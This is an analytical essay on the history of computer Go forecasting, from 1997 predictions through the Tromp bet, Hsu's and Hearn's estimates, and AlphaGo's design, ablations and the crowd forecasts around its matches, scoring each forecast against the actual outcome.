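The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) compares how much searching chess and Go require. Four moves can unfold in 1.5 million ways in chess, with 35 choices per move, and in 1.6 billion ways in Go, with 200. With good pruning, looking 14 plies ahead in chess means examining 50 or 60 billion positions, which Deep Blue could do in four or five minutes. The same search in Go means examining about ten thousand trillion positions, so a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to choose one move.

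More search time would not have been enough, because Go programs also lacked a quick and reliable way to evaluate a position. A group of stones counts only if it is alive, meaning that the opponent cannot capture it, and a single stone can decide whether it is. Hans Berliner told the newspaper that losing one pawn nearly always settles a game between chess champions, whereas a Go player can lose a whole battle at the edge of the board and still win elsewhere.

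Programmers tried to make up for this by building knowledge of Go into their programs. David Fotland, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, gave his program The Many Faces of Go about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, such as "attack a weak group". It considered only five or ten moves in a typical position. Fotland called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and said a program had to "play smart like a person". The newspaper's reporter wrote that a victory over a human champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as real intelligence.

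Many programmers who played Go shared this belief. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) describes an expectation that building a strong Go program might mean working out how human thought operates, and disappointment that it did not. The argument for the belief was flawed because the failure of chess-style search in Go did not rule out success with another kind of search.

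### A prize with a deadline

According to computer-go.info, the Ing Foundation of Taiwan began sponsoring annual tournaments for Go programs in 1987. The winning program could then play three strong young players for further prizes, starting with a large handicap. Whenever it won at least two of the three games, the handicap shrank and the next prize grew. The top prize was NT$40 million, or about US$1.4 million in 1997. Fotland's company, Smart Games, says that winning it required beating a top professional in a best-of-seven match and that the offer was open only through 2000.

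HandTalk, written by the retired chemistry professor Chen Zhixing, progressed furthest through the handicap prizes. In 1995 it won two of three games with a 15-stone handicap, earning NT$100,000, and then won at 13 stones for another NT$133,333, according to computer-go.info. It lost all three games at 11 stones in 1996 but won two of three at that handicap a year later. The site reports that no program ever claimed a prize for a smaller handicap. Smart Games reports instead that programs got stuck at eight stones, but even that was far from an even game.

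Sources also disagree about when the contest ended. According to one page on computer-go.info, the foundation's sponsorship ended after a 2001 tournament, but a report on the same site from the 1999 championship describes the 2000 event as the last. Fotland and the New York Times also gave 2000 as the deadline for the top prize.

A prize is weaker evidence of belief than a bet, because a sponsor may only want to encourage the work. But this prize had a deadline and a stated level of play, so we can calculate how much programs had to improve to win it. In 1997 HandTalk played with an 11-stone handicap, worth 10½ stones, against amateurs of about 6-dan, who were three stones weaker than a 9-dan professional. Programs therefore had to gain 13½ stones in three years, after gaining two in the previous two years.

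At one stone a year, Go programs would have caught up with the best humans in the middle of 2011, a log-ratio error of −0.4. Nobody made this seemingly good forecast, and in 1998 there was a strong reason to distrust its starting point. Jean-loup Gailly had just beaten HandTalk while giving it 17 stones, which put the program below 21 kyu. At the same pace from that level, no program would have become a champion before 2027.

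### Three views from 1997

In July 1997 Piet Hut justified his forecast of a hundred years, "maybe even longer", by telling the New York Times that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program within a few months. Like Dreyfus's remarks about the chess programs of 1965, this described how weak the programs were but did not estimate how fast they were improving. In a 2016 article reprinted by Deccan Herald, Hut admitted to the same reporter that he had been "way off, clearly", and the reporter called his view the prevailing wisdom of 1997.

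That view did not prevail among players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game. Less than a month after Hut's forecast appeared, they put the chance that a computer would become Go champion before 2020 at about 60%. Hal Finney (1997), in *Re: Computers and games*, reported the figure to a mailing list where someone had asked how long humans would stay ahead at Go, now that a program had beaten the world Othello champion six games in a row. Finney took 60% to mean that the players didn't expect a computer champion soon.

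If AlphaGo's victory counts as fulfilling the claim, the price has a Brier score of 0.16, against 0.25 for a coin toss. Because players gave the event a 60% chance of happening before 2020, their median date must also have been before 2020, at most 22.4 years away. The actual wait was 18.6 years, so the implied median was at most +0.3 too late. If they thought every year up to 2020 equally likely, the median would have fallen in April 2016, within a month of Lee Sedol's defeat, but nobody knows how they spread the probability. This was one price on one day in a game, but Finney recorded it long before anyone could tell whether it was accurate.

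The year's third forecast came from people closer to the programs. Darren Cook, a software developer who had researched computer Go since 1993, asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1 dan and when one would beat the world champion. John Tromp, an academic researcher then ranked 1 kyu in the Netherlands, thought the dates they gave for 1 dan were too early. He wondered whether people would give "such optimistic estimates" if they had to back them with $1,000. He offered to bet that no computer would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted.

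Some of that optimism may have come from overrating the programs of the day. Computer-go.info's page on the bet rates the best programs of 1997 at around 1 kyu, one grade below the level Cook had asked about. But by the same site's conversion, HandTalk's win that year implies a rank of about 6 kyu, and Gailly's game suggests that even this was too high.

### Why faster computers stopped helping, and started again

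For most of the next decade, Tromp seemed likely to win his bet. In 2003 it was still notable that Go++, one of the leading programs, had beaten a 5-kyu amateur with a nine-stone handicap. Three years later, Thore Graepel and other Microsoft researchers in Cambridge were training a program on about 180,000 games between strong players. They included the losers' moves because, Graepel said, even a professional who loses plays far better than a computer. He told Taipei Times (2006) that the program played at about 10 kyu.

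Progress in these years was slow, but its exact pace is uncertain. Grace quotes Fotland's warning that the early data is poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. The reason faster processors barely helped is clearer.

A program that uses hand-written rules to pick a few plausible moves cannot find a move the rules exclude, however long it searches. Searching further among the remaining moves does not help much if the evaluation is unreliable, because the highest score among many positions often belongs to one the program has misjudged. The programmer then has to improve the rules, and a new rule can easily interfere with the old ones. computer-go.info's *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup* gives an example from Chen, who modified HandTalk and renamed it Goemate. The new version won only a third of more than 50 games against the old one.

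Monte Carlo tree search let Go programs make good use of extra speed, because more samples make its estimates more accurate. If a move wins about half of its sampled games, the standard error of its estimated win rate is about five percentage points after 100 samples and half a percentage point after 10,000. More samples also let the program search promising lines more deeply. Many processors can share the work.

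Knowledge of Go was still useful with the new method. The 2012 blog post describes the program Zen as having almost none, but readers corrected this in the comments. By their account, MoGo used a handful of patterns and simple rules to choose the moves in its sampled games, while Zen used many patterns and had special code for several common kinds of fight. One reader thought programmers had also become more systematic. He estimated that nine out of ten sensible-looking additions made a program weaker and that it could take several thousand games to identify them, whereas Chen had compared his two versions over about 50 games.

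### Hsu's brute-force machine

Feng-hsiung Hsu of the Deep Blue team made the boldest prediction of these years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he wrote that a Go machine of world champion level could be built within ten years using the brute-force approach that had worked in chess. He pointed out that Go programmers belittled brute force just as chess programmers had before the late 1970s.

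Hsu first estimated how far pruning could shrink Go's search tree. At best, alpha-beta pruning reduces the 200 moves per ply to their square root, about 14. Null-move pruning can reduce the number further. When one side is well ahead, the program skips that side's turn and searches a little less deeply than usual. If that side still has a strong position, the program treats the line as decided and stops searching it. Hsu estimated that this reduces the number to its square root again, leaving about four moves per ply. Deep Blue, which did not use null-move pruning, had to search about six. By Hsu's estimate, a machine no faster than Deep Blue could search 12 plies ahead in Go.

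Judging the positions at the end of those lines took the most computation. Hsu thought that deciding whether one group would live or die could require searching between 1,000 and a million positions, and that a typical game might have more than ten such groups at once. The calculation would be hopeless if every group affected every other, but most battles on a large board are separate, so the program could store the result of one and reuse it until a nearby stone changed something. He hoped this would reduce the search needed to judge a whole position to a million positions at most.

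Faster hardware would have to supply the extra computation for evaluation. Hsu expected a single modern chip to be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue. Using 480 of these chips would add another factor of 100, and ten years of progress in chip-making would add a third factor of 100. The product is a million, which matches his upper estimate of how many times more computation evaluation would need.

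Joshua Shriver (2007) brought up the article on a mailing list for Go programmers, in the thread *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go*. Several of the programmers had already tried null-move pruning. Erik van der Werf said it had made his program's searches much smaller but consistently made the program play worse. Magnus Persson's program had searched deeper without getting any stronger. Don Dailey explained that threats in Go are often indirect and take many moves to develop, so a shallower search after a pass misses them.

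Hsu also had a hunch that Monte Carlo methods would play no significant part in beating the best humans on the full board. One programmer on the list said Hsu had lost his credibility by saying this. Another thought the claim was accurate, since no one had yet shown that the methods could play such a part.

Hsu forecast the date very well. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 8.4 years after Hsu's article, within his limit of ten, and treating ten years as his best guess gives an error of only +0.2. But his argument was wrong, because AlphaGo relied on Monte Carlo tree search and learned judgement rather than the exhaustive search with null-move pruning that he expected. A score based only on dates does not reflect that mistake.

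### Hearn's 32 years

In August 2008, MoGo, running on 800 processors, beat Myungwan Kim by a point and a half. David Doshay, the programmer who had suggested the match, said he was shocked. According to GameSpot's *Pro go player beaten by AI*, he said that programs had improved by nine stones in a year and that he suspected "the next nine will fall quickly now".

Robert Hearn, a researcher at Dartmouth College, did a calculation instead. One of MoGo's programmers had said that the program won 63% of its games against itself when it had twice the computing power, and that this had held so far as the power increased. In rating points that is a gain of about 92 per doubling, somewhat more than the old rule gave for chess. Hearn took it to be worth about half a stone, so a full stone required two doublings, or four times the computing. He assumed that computing power doubled every two years.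 Kim had estimated that a game with eight stones would be hard, which left eight stones to make up:

8 stones × 2 doublings per stone × 2 years per doubling = 32 years

By this reckoning, a supercomputer comparable to the one in the match would be as strong as Kim in 2040. Hearn thought this was surprisingly long, since his intuition was about ten years. He acknowledged that the calculation was optimistic in assuming that gains measured in self-play would continue indefinitely and carry over to human opponents, and pessimistic in assuming that nobody would improve the Monte Carlo method. However, he guessed that better algorithms would shorten the wait by only about a decade.

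The actual wait, measured to Lee Sedol's defeat, was 7.6 years. Hearn's estimate of 32 years scores +2.1, and subtracting a decade improves the score only to +1.5. The ten years he had found intuitively reasonable score +0.4.

The second assumption is the one that failed. If gains from faster hardware had been smaller against people than in self-play, programs would have taken even longer than 32 years, so that can't explain why they arrived early. The handicap games show how much the calculation left out. In March 2012, 3.6 years after Kim's defeat, Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan professional, with four stones. This was a gain of about 5.3 stones over MoGo's result by computer-go.info's conversion. If we use Kim's higher estimate of MoGo's strength, 2 to 3 dan, the gain was still about three stones, compared with the 0.9 that Hearn's rule allowed for.

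Two handicap games can't show how much of the difference came from better programs and how much from other changes, such as the computers they used. But programmers had been working on tree search for only two years when Hearn made his calculation, so treating the method as finished was a much stronger assumption than it would have been for alpha-beta search in chess, which had been refined for decades.

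### The bet comes due

Tromp and Cook settled their bet at the London Open Go Tournament at the end of December 2010. They had replaced the ten games with a best-of-seven match and agreed that $5,000 was a reasonable limit on the price of the hardware. They later agreed that Cook could use a remote computer from the third game on. Cook chose Fotland's program Many Faces of Go, and Tromp beat it 4–0.

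Most Go players who voted on the match had expected Tromp to win. In a poll attached to the forum thread *The Shodan Go Bet*, 22 of 36 people picked him and seven picked the computer. Two thought it was too close to call, and five chose a joke answer.

Several of them believed that the programs' ratings were inflated. John Fairbairn had once helped market a computer for shogi, or Japanese chess, and remembered a senior professional letting it win out of courtesy. He suspected that Go professionals did the same. He also thought that people online did not take games against programs seriously, and that nobody had yet studied the programs' weaknesses properly. He knew that chess programs had lost such weaknesses over time, but doubted that this would happen in Go "except in the very long term". Another player said that he could not lose to a computer in his lifetime.

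A year later, Tromp lost a rerun of the bet. American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012) announced a best-of-five match in January 2012 between Tromp and Yoji Ojima's program Zen, which Zen won 3–1. According to the 2012 blog post, Zen rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012 on KGS, an internet Go server. Some of the blog's readers thought 5 dan on KGS was worth only about 3 dan in Europe, but that would still make Zen stronger than Tromp.

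Tromp originally forecast that a computer would not beat him before 2011, and the forecast held by about a year. Like Levy with his chess bets, Tromp had some influence over the outcome. He was a 1-kyu player when he made the bet and a European 2 dan when he played the match. Zen, the strongest program, was improving at a rate that would take about a year and a half to gain those two grades. Tromp also did not have to face Zen, because its author had kept it out of the match. If Tromp had stayed at 1 kyu and Zen had played, Cook might well have won the $1,000.

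### Extending the line

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength and estimated that they would overtake the best humans in about four years. It took between 4.2 and 5.2 years, depending on the month in 2011 when he made the estimate.

Other people saw the same progress and predicted later dates. In the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, one player called the improvement stunning and noted that Zen had been 1 dan only about two years earlier. The player still guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away, which was about twice as long as it actually took.

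| Forecaster | Event | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Log-ratio error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut, July 1997 | Computer beats humans at Go | 100 years or more | 18.7 years | At least +2.4 |
| Foresight Exchange, August 1997 | Computer Go champion | 60% chance within 22.4 years | 18.6 years | Median at most +0.3 |
| Tromp, 1997 | Computer beats Tromp in a match | Not before 2011 | Until January 2012 | Bound held |
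| Hsu, October 2007 | Machine of champion level | Within 10 years | 8.4 years | Bound held (+0.2 as a best guess) |
| Hearn's calculation, August 2008 | Supercomputer as strong as Kim | 32 years | 7.6 years | +2.1 |
| Hearn's intuition | Same | 10 years | 7.6 years | +0.4 |
| Yamashita, 2011 | Programs overtake the best humans | About 4 years | 4.2–5.2 years | −0.4 to −0.1 |

Hearn extrapolated the effect of hardware while holding the software fixed, whereas Yamashita extrapolated the strength of the programs, which already reflected programmers' improvements. Levy's line through the chess ratings had also worked because the ratings reflected such improvements.

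Some writers doubted that learning would ever contribute much. A 2012 book on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, called such methods hardly usable for Go because a program could not easily learn to estimate accurately who was winning. That was a fair description of the simple models then in use, and the book suggested looking for a new method that could learn to make this estimate and still run quickly. Den Hengst came across the passage after AlphaGo had proved it wrong.

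### A show of hands in June 2012

In June 2012, during a panel discussion at the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of Alan Turing's centenary, someone asked when a computer would beat the best humans at Go. The question went first to Ken Thompson, Belle's co-designer.

Thompson answered with a warning from chess. He recalled a computer championship around 1980 whose participants had guessed when a machine would beat the world champion, and said that everyone except him had been far too optimistic. If he meant the guesses from the 1982 tournament, he misremembered them. The most common guess there was about 2000, three years after it happened, and his own guess of more than 20 years was further off.

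The moderator then asked for a show of hands, starting at 90 years and coming down ten years at a time. Some people raised their hands for several of the distant dates, and a fair number did for ten years. When the moderator asked who thought it would take less than ten years, one man raised his hand, and the audience laughed. He said he based his answer on the combined progress he saw in areas such as the analysis of facial expressions. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui three years and four months later, and Lee Sedol five months after that.

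The show of hands is poor evidence of what the experts believed. Some people apparently took "90 years" to mean about 90 years from now, while others took it to mean any time within the next 90. Someone who expected a computer to win within a decade could have raised a hand at "ten years" and lowered it at "less than ten", thinking the moderator now meant something much sooner. Many people never raised a hand, perhaps because they thought computers would never win or because they did not want to guess in front of their colleagues. The order of the questions and Thompson's warning also pushed the answers towards later dates.

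Even on the most generous interpretation, the group's forecasts tended to be too late. Those who meant ten years had an error of +1.4, and anyone who meant 50 had an error of +3.7. Most of the audience, however distinguished in computer science, were outsiders to Go programming and may not have known what had happened three months earlier.

When Zen beat Takemiya that March, programs were about 3½ stones short of an even game with a 9-dan professional. They had gained between 0.8 and 1.5 stones a year since MoGo's victory in 2008, depending on how strong MoGo had been. At that pace they would close the gap between the middle of 2014 and the middle of 2016. This estimate is based on two handicap games. It also assumes that programs would gain the last few stones as quickly as the earlier ones, which a sceptic in 2012 could reasonably have doubted.

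## Did AlphaGo really arrive a decade early?

Handicap games up to 2012 suggested that programs would catch up with the best Go professionals between 2014 and 2016, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. But the win is usually described as early. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, marking the match's tenth anniversary in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), writes that AlphaGo reached this milestone "a decade before many experts thought possible". People have made this claim since the first public news of the program.

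### Where the ten years came from

In January 2016, Silver, Huang and colleagues reported in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. They called this a feat "previously believed to be at least a decade away" and cited three works. Two are articles that Jonathan Schaeffer and Martin Müller published in 2000 and 2002, before Monte Carlo tree search existed, so they can't show what experts expected in 2015. The third is a May 2014 *Wired* article in which Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, said "maybe ten years".

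Coulom was reluctant to say even that, and said he did not like making predictions. The DeepMind team then applied his figure to an easier achievement, beating Fan Hui. Coulom was discussing games against top professionals, but Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional, about two and a third stones weaker than a 9-dan by computer-go.info's conversion.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the same figure that year in his book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year and that, if this continued, they might beat the world champion "in about a decade". Measured from the book's publication in July 2014, the forecast scores +2.6.

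Bostrom's forecast date doesn't follow very well from his rate of improvement. The best programs had reached 5 or 6 amateur dan on the KGS server, which is three or four grades below a 9-dan professional by computer-go.info's conversion. Bostrom may have counted each of the nine professional grades as a full dan, which would make the gap ten or eleven grades. With the smaller gap, his rate would have given a date of 2017 or 2018, about a year too late.

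Other people mentioned ten years only after AlphaGo's win, when they described what everyone had believed. Toby Manning, who refereed the Fan Hui match, said that Go players had expected to wait "another 10 years or so" (Scientific American, *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*). *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) reports that Victoria Krakovna, an AI researcher, said many experts had not expected such a win within a decade. These are sincere accounts of a general impression, but they come from memory. Hassabis was less definite at the time, telling a news conference in January 2016 that many researchers had expected a wait of five or ten years (Science News, *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go*).

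### Experts who expected it sooner

Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied progress in AI, collected evidence against the claim soon after the announcement. At a conference in January 2015, he had asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, when a computer would be superhuman at Go. Bowling said five years at most. It took about 14 months, which was within his limit. If five years had been his best guess, he would score +2.1, hardly better than Coulom, but he gave it as a maximum, so he presumably expected the event sooner.

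Alex Champandard, a specialist in AI for games, recalled that experts at a meeting around the same time had generally agreed that Google or another large company could speed up progress in Go with a concerted effort. They gave no date, but they identified a factor that the trend left out. Brundage added that he and others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic before anyone outside DeepMind knew about AlphaGo.

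Much of this evidence consists of conversations that people recounted once the answer was known, a weakness it shares with the claim it opposes. Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to survey experts about the future of computer Go. Without a poll, nobody can say what the typical expert believed in 2015, only that informed people disagreed by a factor of at least two.

Progress also sped up just before the announcement. Go programmers began to consider deep neural networks late in 2014, according to computer-go.info. At Facebook, one or two researchers built Darkforest, which reached a solid 5 dan on KGS, two or three grades higher than a few months earlier. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan, reportedly with the help of neural networks. The best programs had gained only about one grade on KGS in the previous three years, so a forecaster who last checked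 in 2014 would have seen only the slow period.

### What was new in AlphaGo

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's policy network, which suggests moves to the tree search, on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on the KGS Go server. It predicted the players' next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best network from any other group. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to play the moves from games it won and less likely to play those from games it lost. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

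The value network, which estimates who will win from a given position, was harder to train. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but have the same winner, so a network trained on the human games memorized their results. The team avoided this by generating 30 million new games with the improved policy network and taking one position from each. The resulting value network was nearly as accurate as playing a position out repeatedly with that policy network, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

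Like earlier programs, AlphaGo adds a bonus for seldom-tried moves to each move's average result, but its bonus also depends on the policy network. It is proportional to

P / (1 + N)

where P is the probability that the policy network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. A plausible move therefore gets attention early, and keeps it only if the results are good. At the end of each path through the tree, AlphaGo takes the average of two estimates, one from the value network and one from a quick playout to the end of the game.

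Running the policy network takes three thousandths of a second, while the simple rule that picks moves in the playouts takes two millionths. Programs with large networks therefore need graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The version that played Fan Hui ran on many machines with a total of 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 GPUs.

### How much came from each part

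Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo with various parts removed and on various machines. They rated all versions on an Elo scale tied to Fan Hui's rating of 2908, where 230 points equal roughly one amateur dan on KGS. The last column of the table converts each version's rating difference from Crazy Stone into dan grades.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo | Grades above Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
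| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1929 | 0 |
| AlphaGo with neither network | 48 | 0 | 1457 | −2.1 |
| AlphaGo without the policy network | 48 | 8 | 2077 | +0.6 |
| AlphaGo without the value network | 48 | 8 | 2416 | +2.1 |
| Complete AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2181 | +1.1 |
| Complete AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2738 | +3.5 |
| Complete AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2890 | +4.2 |
| Complete AlphaGo (Fan Hui match) | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 | +5.3 |
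| Complete AlphaGo | 1,920 | 280 | 3168 | +5.4 |

Handicap games support the figure for the single machine with eight GPUs. That version gave Crazy Stone four stones and won 77% of the games. Under the rules of those games, four stones were worth three free moves, or three grades. The 77% score adds about 0.9 of a grade, which puts that version about 3.9 grades above Crazy Stone.

AlphaGo's whole lead over Crazy Stone depended on its networks, without which it would have been the weaker program. The policy network added between 810 and 960 points and the value network between 470 and 620, depending on which was added first. Most of the lead also depended on hardware. On a machine with one GPU, the complete program was only 252 points ahead of Crazy Stone, so better hardware accounts for the other 959 of the 1,211 points. The two shares add up to far more than 100% because the networks contribute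 little if the machine can't run them fast enough.

Brundage emphasized that hardware alone could raise AlphaGo's rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, from amateur to professional strength. The ratings are correct, but most of that gain came from adding a second GPU. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was already 809 points ahead of Crazy Stone, and going from eight GPUs to 176 added only 250 points, or 56 per doubling. The large cluster therefore accounted for about a fifth of AlphaGo's final lead over Crazy Stone.

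The table leaves out training, which also needed large machines. The policy network took about three weeks to train on 50 GPUs, and the value network took another week. In May 2017, at the match with Ke Jie, Okun reported that the latest AlphaGo ran on a single machine and used a tenth of the computation of the version that beat Lee. Better methods had more than made up for the reduced computation within fourteen months of the Lee match.

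The team's contribution is harder to measure, because nobody can rerun the project with fewer people. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, some of them experts in computer Go, while most earlier programs had one or two authors. The size of the team probably affected when AlphaGo arrived more than how it was designed, since other groups were already combining neural networks with tree search.

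### What the crowds expected

In December 2015, a month before the news about Fan Hui, forecasters on the website Metaculus began estimating the chance that a program would beat a professional during 2016. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reports that their estimate rose from 30% before the announcement to 90% afterwards, though another account puts the earlier figure at about 20%. The forecast stayed below 100% because the Fan Hui match had taken place in 2015 and people weren't sure it was official enough to count.

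The crowd's score on Metaculus suggests that its forecast before the announcement averaged closer to 30% than to 20%. Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* gives the crowd a baseline score of −4.4. This score is the average over time of 100 × (1 + log2 p), where p is the probability the crowd gave to what actually happened, so a constant 50% scores zero. The question was open for 36 days before the announcement and 34 days after it. If the crowd stayed at 90% after the announcement, it must have averaged about 27% before it. A steady 20% before the announcement would have produced a score of about −27, although the forecast may have been at 20% at some point.

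Even 20% was much more optimistic than "a decade away". If the chance is the same every year, 20% a year gives an even chance of success within about three years, and 30% within about two. An even chance within ten years requires only 7% a year. The Metaculus crowd was small and had probably heard about Facebook's program, so it doesn't represent experts in general. But its members were forecasting the same achievement that Silver and colleagues had described as a decade away, and they did so before the news came out.

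Crowd forecasts favoured AlphaGo in the match against Lee. On 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, its estimated chance of winning was 64% on Metaculus and 65% on Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site. Both figures had been fairly stable since early February. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) records 1,224 forecasts from 571 people and a final figure of 98%, but that final figure is little evidence of foresight because AlphaGo had already won the first two games.

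Some of the site's most successful forecasters disagreed with the crowd. One "superforecaster", a title for people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, gave AlphaGo a 5% chance, and another gave it 8%. The first explained on Good Judgment Open that chess computers had taken nine years to get from beating an International Master to beating Kasparov, and that AlphaGo had only five months. He also relied on a claim by Myungwan Kim, the professional who had lost to MoGo in 2008, that AlphaGo would stop improving if it played mostly against itself and would need games against 9-dan professionals to reach their level.

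Another user replied that DeepMind itself had chosen the date and put up a $1 million prize. A team that expected to lose could have waited a few months. DeepMind's actions were the best public evidence of how much AlphaGo had improved since October, but the superforecaster didn't want to "read too much into" them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, later recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance. When others pointed to the crowd's 65%, he said he had meant only superforecasters. The forecasts of 5% and 8% show that some superforecasters gave AlphaGo low odds, but two forecasts are too few to establish the group's average.

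### What Lee and the other players expected

Lee Sedol predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (Youkyung Lee, Associated Press, 2016) reports his view that the program was still slightly weaker than he was and had not had enough time to improve. But he said the result would be very hard to guess "in a year or two years".

His estimate was reasonable for the AlphaGo he had seen. A ratings website gave Fan Hui a 3% chance of beating Lee in a game, which puts Lee about 600 Elo points higher. The distributed version of AlphaGo was 232 points above Fan Hui, so it was about 370 points below Lee and should have won about one game in ten. At that rate, it had about a 1% chance of winning a five-game match. Lee's forecast of 5–0 or 4–1 also implies he expected to win about nine games in ten.

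Lee Sedol misjudged how fast AlphaGo would improve. It had to gain at least 370 rating points in five months to become his equal, and it beat him 4–1.

Most Go players who voted in an online poll agreed with Lee. In Uberdude's (2016) thread, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, 80 of 113 voters chose Lee, 23 chose AlphaGo, and ten thought the match was too close to predict. AlphaGo's 20% share may be too high. After the match, Uberdude congratulated seven people for predicting 4–1 to AlphaGo, but the poll now shows twelve such votes, so five people may have voted after they knew the result.

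Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, had heard more about AlphaGo and gave each side a 50% chance. Schaeffer said he would bet on Lee Sedol because AlphaGo lacked experience, but thought it could succeed "within a year or two". His date forecast scores +3.4, but only because the wait was just seven weeks, and his more important error was picking Lee Sedol to win.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability | Brier score |
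|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, before the Fan Hui news | Program beats a professional in 2016 | 20–30% | 0.64–0.49 |
| Metaculus, after the news | Same | 90% | 0.01 |
| Good Judgment Open, 8 March | AlphaGo beats Lee | 65% | 0.12 |
| Metaculus, before the match | Same | 64% | 0.13 |
| Hajin Lee, January | Same | 50% | 0.25 |
| Two superforecasters, February | Same | 8% and 5% | 0.85 and 0.90 |
| Metaculus, after two games | Lee wins at least one of the last three | 25% | 0.56 |

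The crowd seems to have overreacted to AlphaGo's first two wins. The 73 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* gave Lee a 25% chance, or about 9% per game, and he won the fourth game. The crowds' good scores on the match itself come from a single event, and someone who simply trusted DeepMind's confidence would have done as well or better.

### Was it a discontinuity?

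One way to measure a jump is to count how many years of earlier progress it equals. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of more than ten years in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, equalled four years and coincided with the Swedish rating list's switch to faster computers.

The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 5.3 grades above Crazy Stone, or about five years of progress at Bostrom's rate of one grade a year. According to Grace, programs went from beginner to superhuman play in the thirty years before 2017. That is roughly 1.3 grades a year, at which rate the same gain would take four years. Lee was almost seven grades above Crazy Stone on the same scale, so matching him took between five and seven years of progress at these rates. A forecaster who had all these ratings in late 2015 and assumed one grade a year would have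 expected the champion to lose in about 2022, so by this measure AlphaGo was about six years early.

Handicap games against people suggest a smaller jump or none, because they put programs only 3½ stones below a 9-dan professional as early as 2012. Hiroshi Yamashita's extrapolation from 2011 was also within about a year of the right date. The two measures can't both be right, because if AlphaGo was five stones stronger than the other programs, and they were 3½ stones below the top, it was already stronger than Lee in October. That is hard to believe of a program that lost two of five informal, faster games to Fan Hui. Perhaps professionals had not tried their hardest in the handicap games, as some Go players suspected. AlphaGo's results against other programs may also have exaggerated its strength against people, as self-play matches did in chess.

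Brundage argued that people should be slightly less surprised by AlphaGo once they took its resources into account. He wanted to track the best play by small teams with modest hardware separately from the best play with a large company's resources. Comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes the two. He also thought forecasters who extended the trend should have allowed for a much larger effort.

Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson. He argued that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go despite containing very little innovation compared with existing AI techniques, in a passage reproduced in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*. He wrote that its technical ancestors were not "smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". According to the same page, the economist Robin Hanson thinks the answer matters less, because Go is a single narrow skill and a jump there need not mean a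 jump in broad ability.

Brundage and Yudkowsky disagree less about the facts than about what forecasters should learn from them. Brundage attributes the departure from the trend to an influx of money, people and hardware. That explanation would have helped forecasters in 2014 only if they could have foreseen that a large company would take up Go. The experts at Champandard's meeting had considered the possibility, but nobody could have predicted it from the programs' ratings. People who extrapolated chess ratings had faced the same problem with IBM.

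The dispute also depends on whether progress inside DeepMind was sudden, and there is little evidence about that. One question raised on Issawiki is how good the team's second-best design was, which would show whether one idea made the difference. Uberdude mentioned a report from someone who had attended a talk that AlphaGo was about 3 dan in February 2015. Uberdude also guessed that it was at least a European 8 dan when it played Fan Hui eight months later. Outsiders saw none of the versions in between, but if both figures are roughly right, AlphaGo gained more than half a grade a month. That is several times faster than any earlier Go program improved, though it is still a steep climb rather than a single leap.

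## How close are today's programs to a real ceiling?

By 2017 the best programs were stronger than any human at both chess and Go, which left perfect play as the only standard to measure them against. Their progress could stop because they reach perfect play or because their particular method can't improve any further. It could also seem to stop because the rating scale no longer registers improvement, and this limit is the easiest to mistake for the other two.

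### Games with a known answer

Researchers have worked out the result of perfect play in several simpler games. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three meanings of "solved". A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it. It is weakly solved if we also have a strategy that achieves this result from the starting position. It is strongly solved if we know the result of every position that can arise.

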